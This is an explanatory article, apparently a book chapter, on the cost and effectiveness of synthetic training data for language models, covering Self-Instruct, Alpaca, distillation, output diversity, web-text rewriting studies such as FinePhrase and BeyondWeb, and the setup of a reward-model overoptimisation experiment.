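Wang and colleagues first wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with one worked example. Each prompt was a numbered list of eight instructions from the pool for GPT-3 to continue. Six were written by people and two by GPT-3, to add variety. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, the inputs tended to belong to one class. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore had it write the class label first for these tasks, and then a matching input.

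A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with theirs. Like the word-overlap measures described earlier, it misses paraphrases. Other rules removed instructions about images or graphs, exact duplicates, and outputs that only repeated the input.

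The result was 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One author checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable and 54% of the examples were valid throughout. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score against reference answers on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written data, scored 40.8. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should, so much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like, which faulty examples can also teach.

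Two of their other results matter for the price. Human ratings of the fine-tuned model almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions, so the remaining two-thirds of the data added little. When a newer InstructGPT model rewrote all the outputs, the fine-tuned model improved by 10%. Taori and colleagues used a stronger generator from the start.

### The split of the bill

| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
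|---|---|---|
| Generating the data | about $600 | under $500 |
| Fine-tuning | $338 | under $100 |

Generating the data cost more than training in both projects, and it made up a larger share of Alpaca's total cost because the student model was so small. Training Alpaca took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs), or 24 GPU-hours at roughly $4 each.

Wang and colleagues also paid for far more text than they kept when they built the Self-Instruct dataset. At OpenAI's price of $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, $600 bought 30 million tokens. The instructions, inputs and outputs they kept amount to about 3 million words, or roughly 4 million tokens, so they paid for about 7.5 tokens per token kept. The rest were presumably rejected text and the examples included in every prompt.

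Neither bill includes the time spent writing the seed tasks. Alpaca was also legally restricted because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research and later took down the public demo, partly because of hosting costs.

### When fine-tuning beats a long prompt

A developer can also skip training and put the instructions and examples in every request, but the model then has to read them on each call. Suppose the shop from the first section uses a 2,000-token prompt, and a fine-tuned student with 7 billion parameters would do equally well without it. A generator with 70 billion parameters writes 52,000 examples of 300 tokens each, or 15.6 million tokens, and the student trains on them for three epochs.

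- Generation: 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- Training: 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10⁶ × 3 ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- Saving per call: 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2,000 = 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP

Dividing the total cost by the saving per call gives a break-even point of about 148,000 calls. A shop that receives 1,000 customer messages a day would reach it in about five months. The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions.

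| Change to the example | Break-even point (calls) |
|---|---|
| None | 148,000 |
| 16,000 examples instead of 52,000 | 46,000 |
| One sample in four passes the filter | 382,000 |
| The same, and a 70-billion-parameter model scores every sample | 694,000 |
| The generator processes 7.5 tokens per token kept, as in Self-Instruct | 655,000 |
| A cache supplies the prompt in nine calls out of ten | 1.3 million |
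| A cache supplies the prompt in every call | 13 million |
| The long prompt would go to the 70-billion-parameter model | 13,000 |

Prompt caching has the biggest effect on how much fine-tuning saves. The server stores its intermediate results for the fixed 2,000 tokens and reuses them, so the only extra work is for each new token to attend to the stored ones. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this takes 4 × 32 × 2,000 × 4,096 FLOP, or about 10⁹ per token. (The factor is 4 here rather than 2 because the earlier formula averages over a whole text, and the first tokens in a text have few tokens before them.) For a call with 300 new tokens, fine-tuning then saves only about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The cache also takes up memory, which a FLOP count doesn't include. For a developer who rents the model, caching saves whatever discount the provider offers on cached tokens.

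The last row shows the opposite case, in which only the large model can do the task from a prompt. The student then replaces both the large model and the prompt, and the savings cover the initial investment after 13,000 calls.

When the base model changes, the developer can usually reuse the prompt with small changes but has to train the student again. If the old examples are still good enough, it takes another 70,000 calls to make up for the retraining. Someone who changes base models every six months would therefore need nearly 400 calls a day, or a little over 800 if they generate new examples each time. *MENTOR* (2025), which teaches small models to use tools, also describes the benefit as depending on the number of later queries. Generating its teacher examples, which only has to be done once, took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

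All of this assumes that the student is as good without the prompt as with it.

### Style and ability

The most influential challenge to that assumption was *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), published two months after Alpaca. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than the untuned ones, and sometimes worse.

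The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same question was also a list 83% of the time, so that student had almost nothing left to learn about when to use one. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge or much time could easily take a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one. This also weakens Alpaca's 90 to 89 result, which rests on five people's preferences.

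Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more.

| Training data | 7B accuracy | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 generated factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%, so training on the narrow data closed almost two-thirds of the larger student's gap to ChatGPT. The shop's chatbot is closer to this case, since it only has to learn one policy and one kind of conversation.

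Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it already knows, and that a better base model helps more than additional imitation data. Lambert attributes more to the teacher model, saying that synthetic data became useful for post-training only with GPT-4-class models, because GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 were too unreliable to write or check it. The two explanations are compatible but hard to separate, because base models, teachers and datasets all improved together. OpenThoughts 3, at about 10 billion tokens, is more than sixty times the size of the largest dataset in the 2023 experiments. Recent student models do gain ability that style cannot explain, at least in mathematics, where a program checks the answer.

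### When the student writes and the teacher scores

Alpaca's student was fine-tuned only on text by another model, so once it makes a mistake, it may be in a situation that its training data doesn't cover. On-policy distillation tries to fix this by having the student write the answers. The teacher computes its own probabilities for each next token in those answers, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. This gives the student feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning with a correctness reward gives one score for the whole answer.

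Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes matching reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost. According to Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, a model reached 70% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920. This is about a tenfold reduction, smaller than the 30x in the article's title. At Alpaca's $4 per GPU-hour, the two runs would cost about $7,200 and $72,000.

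Storing the teacher's scores can lower the cost further. Normally the teacher must score new answers throughout training. Lightning OPD, as *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, instead collects answers once from a student that has already gone through SFT, and saves the teacher's probabilities for those tokens. LabIndex's summary of the method, *Lightning OPD*, reports 69.9% on AIME 2024 after 30 GPU-hours, or about $120 at the same rate, and a fourfold speedup over the usual procedure. Those 30 hours are best read as the compute for the last step alone. The method also needs the same teacher for SFT and distillation, because a mismatch introduces an error that the stored scores can't correct. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* adds that storing one number per token can flatten the student's probabilities, and proposes storing a compact distribution instead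 to try to avoid this.

A comparison at equal compute is much less favourable to distillation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, counted 10N FLOP per generated token for GRPO, where N is the student's size. This equals the earlier total for reinforcement learning, except that 2N goes to recomputing each token's probability instead of running the reward model. Distillation adds 2 FLOP per teacher parameter for each token. For a student with 4 billion parameters, a teacher with 8 billion raises the compute per token by 40%, and one with 32 billion multiplies it by 2.6.

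The students would have to learn from far fewer tokens to make up for this, but in these experiments they didn't. The 4-billion-parameter student got the following results on programming problems.

| Training method | Best reported accuracy | FLOP used |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.4% | 0.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Distillation from the 8-billion-parameter teacher | 36.7% | 45.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Distillation from the 32-billion-parameter teacher | 28.7% | 68.7 × 10¹⁸ |

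GRPO beat distillation even when Liu and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics problems that the teacher usually solved and the student almost never did, where detailed feedback should help most. The distilled students' answers also grew until they hit the length limit, so every training step took more compute. Distillation did beat GRPO on mathematics when training used one answer per question instead of eight, but not on code or on a mixture of subjects.

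Answer length can have the opposite effect. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, the student quickly picked up its teacher's more concise reasoning, which saved more time than running the teacher added. Distillation doesn't always give the tenfold saving, however. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), distillation runs averaged about 16 hours and reinforcement learning runs about 14. Liu and colleagues note that published comparisons in GPU-hours often use different numbers of answers per question for the two methods, or don't report them.

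The teacher's origin made the clearest difference. When Liu and colleagues trained the student with GRPO and then distilled the trained version into the original student, distillation needed only a fiftieth of the FLOP that GRPO had used. This saves no compute for a single subject, since the developer already has the trained model, but it is useful for combining specialists. Training one model on mathematics and another on code, then distilling both into a single student, took 42% less compute in total than using GRPO on both subjects together to reach the same accuracy. Distillation added only 5.2% to the compute used to train the specialists.

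### Why one prompt keeps producing the same examples

Cheaper training doesn't help if the examples are repetitive. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can move a model's variety towards that of its target, whether the model starts with too little variety or too much. A student model can therefore learn a dataset's lack of variety as well as its content.

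Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured repetition by sending GPT-5-mini the same request for five items 200 times. They counted an item from the last 50 batches as a near-duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of any item from the first 50. Near-duplicates made up 4% of the items in the last 50 batches for sustainable packaging ideas, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 34% for exam questions in biology and computer science.

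Lingo and Chhajer call this cross-batch mode collapse, but the model doesn't change between batches. Each call has no record of the others and draws from the same distribution, so common ideas recur as the collection grows. If the model had K equally likely kinds of question, the chance that a new question matched any of the first 250 would be 1 − (1 − 1/K)²⁵⁰. A result of 34% corresponds to a K of about 600, so a developer who wanted 52,000 different exam questions from that prompt would run out very early. Real distributions are uneven, so the first repeats come sooner and many questions appear only rarely.

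Much of the unevenness may come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Human raters tend to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that they favour answers the base model finds more probable, even between answers that are equally correct. This is called typicality bias. The formula from the previous section shows how it can narrow the output. If raters add γ · ln π_ref(y) to an answer's true quality r(y), the target distribution becomes

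π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + γ/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

If two jokes are equally good but one starts out twice as likely as the other, then with γ = 0.4 and β = 0.1 the exponent is 5, and the likelier joke ends up 32 times as likely as the other. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would also learn the raters' bias more accurately.

### Remedies in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to run the same prompt with several random seeds. Lingo and Chhajer pooled three such runs, 3,010 ideas in all, and removed the near-duplicates. This took three times as much generation as a single run. They scored novelty by multiplying how unexpected the model judged an idea to be by its distance from the nearest earlier idea. By the last batch, this score had fallen to 21.6% of its starting value. With their own more elaborate method it fell to 23.6%, give or take 3.5 points, so neither method was clearly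 better. Changing the examples in the prompt, as Self-Instruct does, at least gives the model a different starting point each time.

A persona does something similar by asking the model to answer as a particular kind of person, which adds perhaps twenty tokens to the prompt. Lingo and Chhajer's prompt includes one, but they did not test its effect separately. In their closest test, they asked the model for packaging as someone from another industry, such as aerospace, might design it. Of the resulting ideas, 97.2% passed the filters, compared with 90.8% when the prompt asked for ideas in neglected categories. This shows that changing the viewpoint is an easy way to get new ideas, but not how much better it works than a plain prompt.

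Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several answers at once, each with a probability, and then drawing from that list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A model asked for one joke tends to return the most typical one, but a typical list of jokes has to contain different ones.

Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list of answers, not from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 89.3% of the possibilities with Llama 8B and 77.6% with GPT-4o, while the plain request covered 92.4% and 92.8%. Adding probabilities to the plain request raised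 Llama's coverage to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's to 87.2%. The probabilities add perhaps ten tokens per answer, or about 3% for a 300-token example, but a developer who generates five answers and keeps one pays for all five.

Lingo and Chhajer filter out any idea to which the model assigns a probability of 0.10 or more. This filter would reject 852 of 1,000 ideas from the plain prompt, including 826 that were not near-duplicates of anything. The stated probabilities were also almost uncorrelated with how typical an idea was by its embedding (−0.065). The filter is a poor fit for the shop because it is meant to remove obvious subjects, and customers do ask about some of these, such as late parcels.

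Memory across batches has better support. Dynamic Context Evolution, Lingo and Chhajer's full method, stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects new ones that are too similar. It also rewrites the prompt for each batch, listing ten recent ideas and five from crowded areas to avoid, along with the number of ideas in each category. Repetition fell to zero in all three subjects, but any method with the duplicate filter would do the same, because the filter and the measure use the same threshold. With a different embedding model, the plain prompt's repetition rate for packaging ideas dropped from 4% to 0.8%.

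The number of ideas the duplicate filter rejects is more informative, because it shows whether the rewritten prompt steers the model away from earlier ideas. Both versions below also use the probability filter.

| Generator and subject | Rejected without prompt rewriting | Rejected with it | Extra compute per batch at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, packaging | 30.1% | 11.0% | 27% |
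| GPT-5-mini, exam questions | 15.5% | 8.1% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini, packaging | 5.7% | 5.0% | under 1% |

The last column follows from the number of ideas kept. On Claude Haiku, rewriting leaves 890 ideas instead of 699, or 27% more, so it saves compute per idea only if the longer prompt increases total compute by less than 27%. A few hundred tokens of memory would be worthwhile for batches of long examples, but probably not for batches of short ones, where the only benefit would be variety. Lingo and Chhajer found some evidence that rewriting increases variety. With it, the packaging ideas formed 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, while the plain prompt gave 2, 14 and 17. With a smaller minimum cluster size, however, the plain prompt produced more clusters.

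The whole method cost $0.50 to $0.60 per 1,000 candidates, of which embeddings were less than a cent. That total includes the generation that a plain prompt would also need. At that rate, 52,000 candidates would cost about $30, compared with almost $500 for Alpaca's data, although each candidate here is only a short description.

The evidence that the added variety makes a better student is mixed. Lingo and Chhajer trained small classifiers to sort the generated items into categories. On packaging, data from the full method gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed items against false alarms) of 30.5%, compared with 15.2% for the plain prompt. On exam questions, with the number of categories held equal, the full method scored 12.7% and the plain prompt 83.8%, but the full method had only 54 training examples left, compared with 355 for the plain prompt. A looser duplicate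 threshold raised the full method's score to 44.9%. Lingo and Chhajer tested each classifier on held-out items from its own dataset, so the plain prompt's high score may partly reflect near-copies of questions appearing in both the training and test data.

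## Rewriting web text at the scale of a trillion tokens

When developers send a model the same prompt many times, the answers soon start to repeat, as GPT-5-mini's exam questions did. Asking the model to rewrite a different web page each time avoids much of this repetition. Developers use rewriting mainly for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. Good web pages are limited, and training on the same ones repeatedly helps less and less. A rewriting pipeline is not purely synthetic, because people wrote the original pages.

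In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) says that 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in the company's Nemotron-CC dataset are synthetic. He puts the figure for Microsoft's Phi-4 at about 400 billion, or 40% of its training data. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) write that the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 report using or benefiting from rewritten text.

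### The FinePhrase experiments

For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to find out which choices matter most when synthesizing such data. The work, led from the AI company Hugging Face, produced a public dataset called FinePhrase.

In each experiment, Niklaus and colleagues used one prompt to have a generator rewrite about 10.5 billion tokens of web text. They then trained a new student model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half rewritten and half original. The default generator was the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Both halves normally came from the pages that a classifier had rated highest for educational value in FineWeb, a large web dataset. The researchers changed the prompt, the generator and the source one at a time to measure the effect of each.

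Each student model's overall score is the average of its scores in six categories, which together contain twelve tests. The scores are low because the models were small and had little training. In a separate check, scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.49 across random seeds, so a gap of a few tenths is weak evidence of a real difference.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| High-quality FineWeb alone | 11.82 |
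| DCLM alone, the best web dataset in the comparison | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten as textbook-like passages | 11.81 |
| Half rewritten as summaries | 13.01 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as a table with a question about it | 14.83 |
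| Half rewritten as a mathematics problem with a solution | 15.31 |

Changing the prompt made a difference of 3.5 points with the same generator and source. Plain paraphrases beat the original pages but not DCLM, while most formats that added questions or clear steps beat both.

Some of this gain may come from practice with the test format. SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a passage, makes up one-twelfth of the overall score. With the best generator, SmolLM2, the four newest prompts (tutorials, frequently asked questions, tables and mathematics) beat DCLM by an average of 2.78 points overall and 17.1 points on SQuAD v2, so that one test accounts for about half of the lead. DCLM did better on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues also caution that a better match to the test format is not the same as better data.

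The source pages mattered less when the other half of the training data was high-quality. Students trained on half high-quality FineWeb and half rewritten low-quality pages scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for high-quality FineWeb alone. Developers can therefore rewrite and use pages they would otherwise discard. When the other half was also low-quality web text, the score fell to 9.63.

### Consistent output and repeated templates

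Data from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 16.55 across the four newest prompts, while data from five other model families of similar size averaged between 14.49 and 15.54. SmolLM2 had the highest average even though, when asked for mathematics problems, it wrote text with no digits in 23% of cases and got only 57% of its equations right. Qwen 3 almost always wrote a mathematics problem and got 79% of its equations right, but its data had the lowest average of the six.

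Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to template collapse, in which a generator puts different content into the same form. Of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:", and there were only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2.

The variety of openings can't fully explain the results. Gemma 3 had 1,857 different openings but averaged only 14.72, while Falcon 3 had 476 and came second with 15.54. Across the experiments, consistent formatting correlated only weakly with the student's score (−0.29). SmolLM2 had also trained on rewriting tasks, which may have helped. Even its mistakes may have been useful. Given the mathematics prompt and a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, it failed to write a proper mathematics problem, but the question it wrote and answered about who he was is good practice for a test of reading.

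### The size of the generator

A larger generator uses more compute per token, so developers need to know whether its text is better. Niklaus and colleagues compared five sizes of Gemma 3 using the mathematics prompt.

| Generator parameters | Overall score | SQuAD v2 (reading) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 44.42 | 10.60 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 53.81 | 12.36 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 46.03 | 13.51 |
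| 12 billion | 14.68 | 43.39 | 13.96 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 42.08 | 14.30 |

They conclude that generators above 1 billion parameters bring no further benefit for most prompts. The overall scores support this, and students with up to 6.2 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. The 1-billion-parameter generator has the highest overall score, but without SQuAD v2 all three larger generators would be slightly ahead. The mathematics score also rises with every increase in generator size. The results are therefore good evidence that a large generator is seldom worth its compute, but much weaker evidence that a small one writes better data. A long prompt that told the model to plan before rewriting also worked better with a larger generator, scoring 13.73 at 1 billion parameters and 14.58 at 4 billion.

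Two other studies also found a limit to the benefit of larger generators, but at larger sizes. Maini and colleagues rewrote text with Llama 3 models, and the students trained on it had an average accuracy of 47.3% with a generator of 1 billion parameters, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced better data than a 3-billion one. A 70-billion-parameter version did no better than the 8-billion one with questions and answers, and did worse with polished prose.

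The limit therefore depends on the prompt, the model family and the measure, but in all three studies it was far below the size of the largest models. A likely reason is that the page supplies the facts and the generator only has to restate them. General ability was also a poor predictor of training data quality when Maini and colleagues compared four generators. OLMo 2, with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest benchmark scores but produced the best training data.

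### Generation compute and training compute

For the final FinePhrase dataset, Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to write 486 billion tokens. Suppose a developer combines these with an equal amount of web text and trains a student on all 972 billion tokens once. If the generator has N_g parameters, the student has N_s and a share f of the training tokens is synthetic, the rules in the first section give

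generation compute ÷ training compute = f × N_g ÷ (3 × N_s)

The 1.7-billion-parameter generator uses 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for the whole dataset. A 27-billion-parameter generator would use 2.6 × 10²².

| Student parameters | Training FLOP | Generation as a share of training, 1.7-billion generator | Generation as a share of training, 27-billion generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 7.0 × 10²¹ | 24% | 375% |
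| 8 billion | 4.7 × 10²² | 3.5% | 56% |
| 70 billion | 4.1 × 10²³ | 0.4% | 6.4% |

These figures leave out the compute for reading the pages. FinePhrase's outputs average 360 tokens, so if the page and instructions together came to 720 tokens, counting them would triple the FLOP.

Generation compares less favourably with training in GPU time than in FLOP. Niklaus and colleagues needed about 14,700 H100 GPU-hours to generate FinePhrase, which works out at about 31 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, or 3% of the chip's peak speed. Training uses the hardware much better because it doesn't generate tokens one at a time. If training runs at 40% of peak speed, the 1.2-billion-parameter student needs about 4,900 GPU-hours, so generation takes a quarter of the FLOP of training but three times the GPU-hours. At the same speed, the 8-billion-parameter student needs about 33,000 GPU-hours, more than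 twice as many as generation.

If M models train on the same dataset, each accounts for 1/M of the compute used to generate it. To bring each student's share down to 10% of its training FLOP, three students with 1.2 billion parameters would have to share the SmolLM2 data, but 38 such students would have to share data from the 27-billion-parameter generator. The choice between fine-tuning and a long prompt depended on the number of later uses in much the same way.

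REWIRE's developers used a large generator, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues estimate that generating 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 GPU-hours. Developers would have to train 24 models on REWIRE before its generation compute per model fell to that of FinePhrase used for a single model. Public release makes such reuse easier, since other developers can train on the data without generating it again.

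Finding a good recipe also takes compute. At FinePhrase's speed, generating a trillion tokens would take about 30,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as the final dataset took. The search probably took more than that, because one experiment with the 27-billion-parameter generator took more than 15 GPU-months, or about 11,000 GPU-hours.

The cost of this computing is modest for a company that trains large models. At the rental price Tramel gives, $2.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, FinePhrase would cost $37,000 to $44,000, or $76 to $91 per billion tokens. His estimate for a larger, 3-billion-parameter generator on the same chip is only $14 to $35 per billion tokens, so estimates of this kind may be too low.

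### BeyondWeb's claim of 7.7 times faster training

Maini and colleagues developed the rewriting method BeyondWeb at DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on several datasets. A model trained with BeyondWeb needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. The claim that training was up to 7.7 times faster comes from this comparison.

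The comparison counts only training tokens and leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic text. We can estimate the difference this makes by assuming that 40% of the 23.2 billion tokens are synthetic, the share Maini and colleagues describe for their comparisons of synthetic datasets.

| Compute in the comparison | Advantage over RedPajama |
|---|---|
| Training only | 7.7 times |
| Training and writing with a 3-billion-parameter generator | 7.4 times |
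| Training and writing with an 8-billion-parameter generator | 6.8 times |
| The same, with two tokens read for each token written | 5.5 times |

Tramel estimates an advantage of 6.9 times with the smaller generator and 5.8 times with the larger one. These estimates are lower than the figures in the matching table rows because he counts generation for all 23.2 billion tokens, but most of the advantage remains. In GPU-hours, the advantage would be about 5.7 times if the generator wrote as fast as SmolLM2 did for FinePhrase, and less with a larger generator.

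The choice of baseline matters more. BeyondWeb rewrites pages selected for quality from DCLM, while RedPajama is minimally filtered, so some of the advantage may come from better pages. Against the high-quality synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, the claimed advantage is only 2.7 times. However, a smaller experiment by Maini and colleagues suggests that page quality matters less than rewriting. Adding rewritten low-quality pages to good web text raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over adding unrewritten ones, and rewriting high-quality pages instead added another 0.6.

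DatologyAI has not released the BeyondWeb data, so others cannot easily check the claim. Niklaus and colleagues tested two prompts that they attribute to BeyondWeb, one for summarising a text and one for continuing it, and neither beat DCLM. This is weak evidence against BeyondWeb, because Maini and colleagues used both prompts as simple baselines. In their tests, the full method reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for summaries and 46.2% for continuations.

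### How much synthetic text to include

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, to compare different kinds and amounts of synthetic text. Mistral 7B rewrote pages from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, as either polished prose or questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from outlines based on those pages. The researchers judged the trained models mainly by how well they predicted natural text from a range of sources.

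Kang and colleagues found that rewritten text alone was no better than the original web text, but a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same prediction quality 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. This speedup doesn't account for the compute used to generate the rewritten text. When training a model with 1 billion parameters, generating a third of the tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model adds 78% to training compute, which would reduce the speedup to between 2.8 and 5.6 times. Kang and colleagues also extrapolated their results to 8 trillion tokens, far beyond their largest runs.

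The best share of polished prose was about 30% at every scale tested. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% for small models and datasets towards 30% for larger ones. In the FinePhrase experiments, however, scores were highest with 60% to 80% synthetic text. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. Predicting natural text requires many writing styles, which original web pages supply, while answering test questions benefits from practice with questions and answers. A developer therefore can't adopt the best share from one study without considering what the model is for.

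Training only on synthetic textbooks gave clearly worse predictions than training on web text. A 1-billion-parameter student trained on one-third textbooks overtook one trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a student trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind. Kang and colleagues compare this to predictions of model collapse, but they tested only a single round of training, so the result doesn't show how losses build up over generations.

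### Writing without a source page

Microsoft's Phi models made textbook-style synthetic data well known. Tramel reports that Phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023 trained on about 7 billion synthetic tokens, solved 50.6% of the problems in the HumanEval programming test, rivalling models ten times its size. Cosmopedia was a public attempt to apply the approach more widely. Its developers used Mixtral 8x7B to write about 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories from prompts based on web topics.

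Cosmopedia, which took over 10,000 GPU-hours to generate, was much less effective as general training data. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, it scored 10.33, below high-quality FineWeb's 11.82. Maini and colleagues found that training on web page summaries written by an 8-billion-parameter model gave almost the same accuracy as training on Cosmopedia (46.7% and 47.1%). Much of the benefit of generated textbooks may therefore come from packing information into fewer words, which a small model can also do by summarising an existing page.

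The other advantage of a source page is variety. Let X be the input to the generator and Y the text it writes. Their relationship is

H(Y) = I(X; Y) + H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the output, a measure of its total variety. H(Y | X) is the variety among different outputs from the same input, and I(X; Y) is the variety that comes from changing the input. With a fixed prompt, X never changes and I(X; Y) is zero, so all the variety has to come from random sampling. A list of 1,000 equally likely topics can add at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If each page in FinePhrase went through all four prompts, there were about 340 million pages, which could add up to 19.6 nats.

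Rare subjects benefit most from including a web page in the prompt. A model asked for a customer question will almost never write about shipping a cello to Greenland, but it will if the page is about that. The model still has to keep the rare details, and some prompts lead it to discard much of the page. For example, a mathematics problem based on a long article may use only two of its numbers.

Source pages do less to vary the form of the output, as Qwen 3's repeated openings show. Using several prompts can help. Maini and colleagues found that the benefit of a single format, such as questions and answers, levelled off during long training runs, while BeyondWeb's mixture of formats kept its advantage. Tramel cites a similar result from Kimi K2, in which training once on ten different rewrites of a text worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite.

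Models trained only on synthetic text have had mixed results. SYNTH, a fully synthetic 80-billion-token dataset from 2025, took only about 4,000 GPU-hours to generate but scored 10.03 in the FinePhrase comparison, slightly below Cosmopedia. Training on rewritten pages without any original text gave better results.

| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
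| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four formats scored higher than the original web pages, which scored 11.82. For mathematics problems, adding original text barely changed the overall score but raised the HellaSwag result from 6.99 to 7.68. For tutorials, it raised the overall score by two points, mostly by improving reading comprehension.

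## Measuring overoptimisation with a simulated human judge

When a developer selects answers by score, some are selected only because the scorer overrated them. To find out when these mistakes start to do harm, researchers have to compare the score with human judgement at many stages of optimisation, which takes a very large number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of the people. From experiments at OpenAI, they derived formulas for how this model's score, called the gold reward, rises and then falls during optimisation. Many later studies have copied the design.

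### The experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues sampled 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as better. They set aside 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000. The proxies learned from the gold model's labels just as an ordinary reward model learns from people's.

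Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They used best-of-n, with up to 60,000 answers per prompt, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They scored the results with the gold model but did not optimise against it. They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

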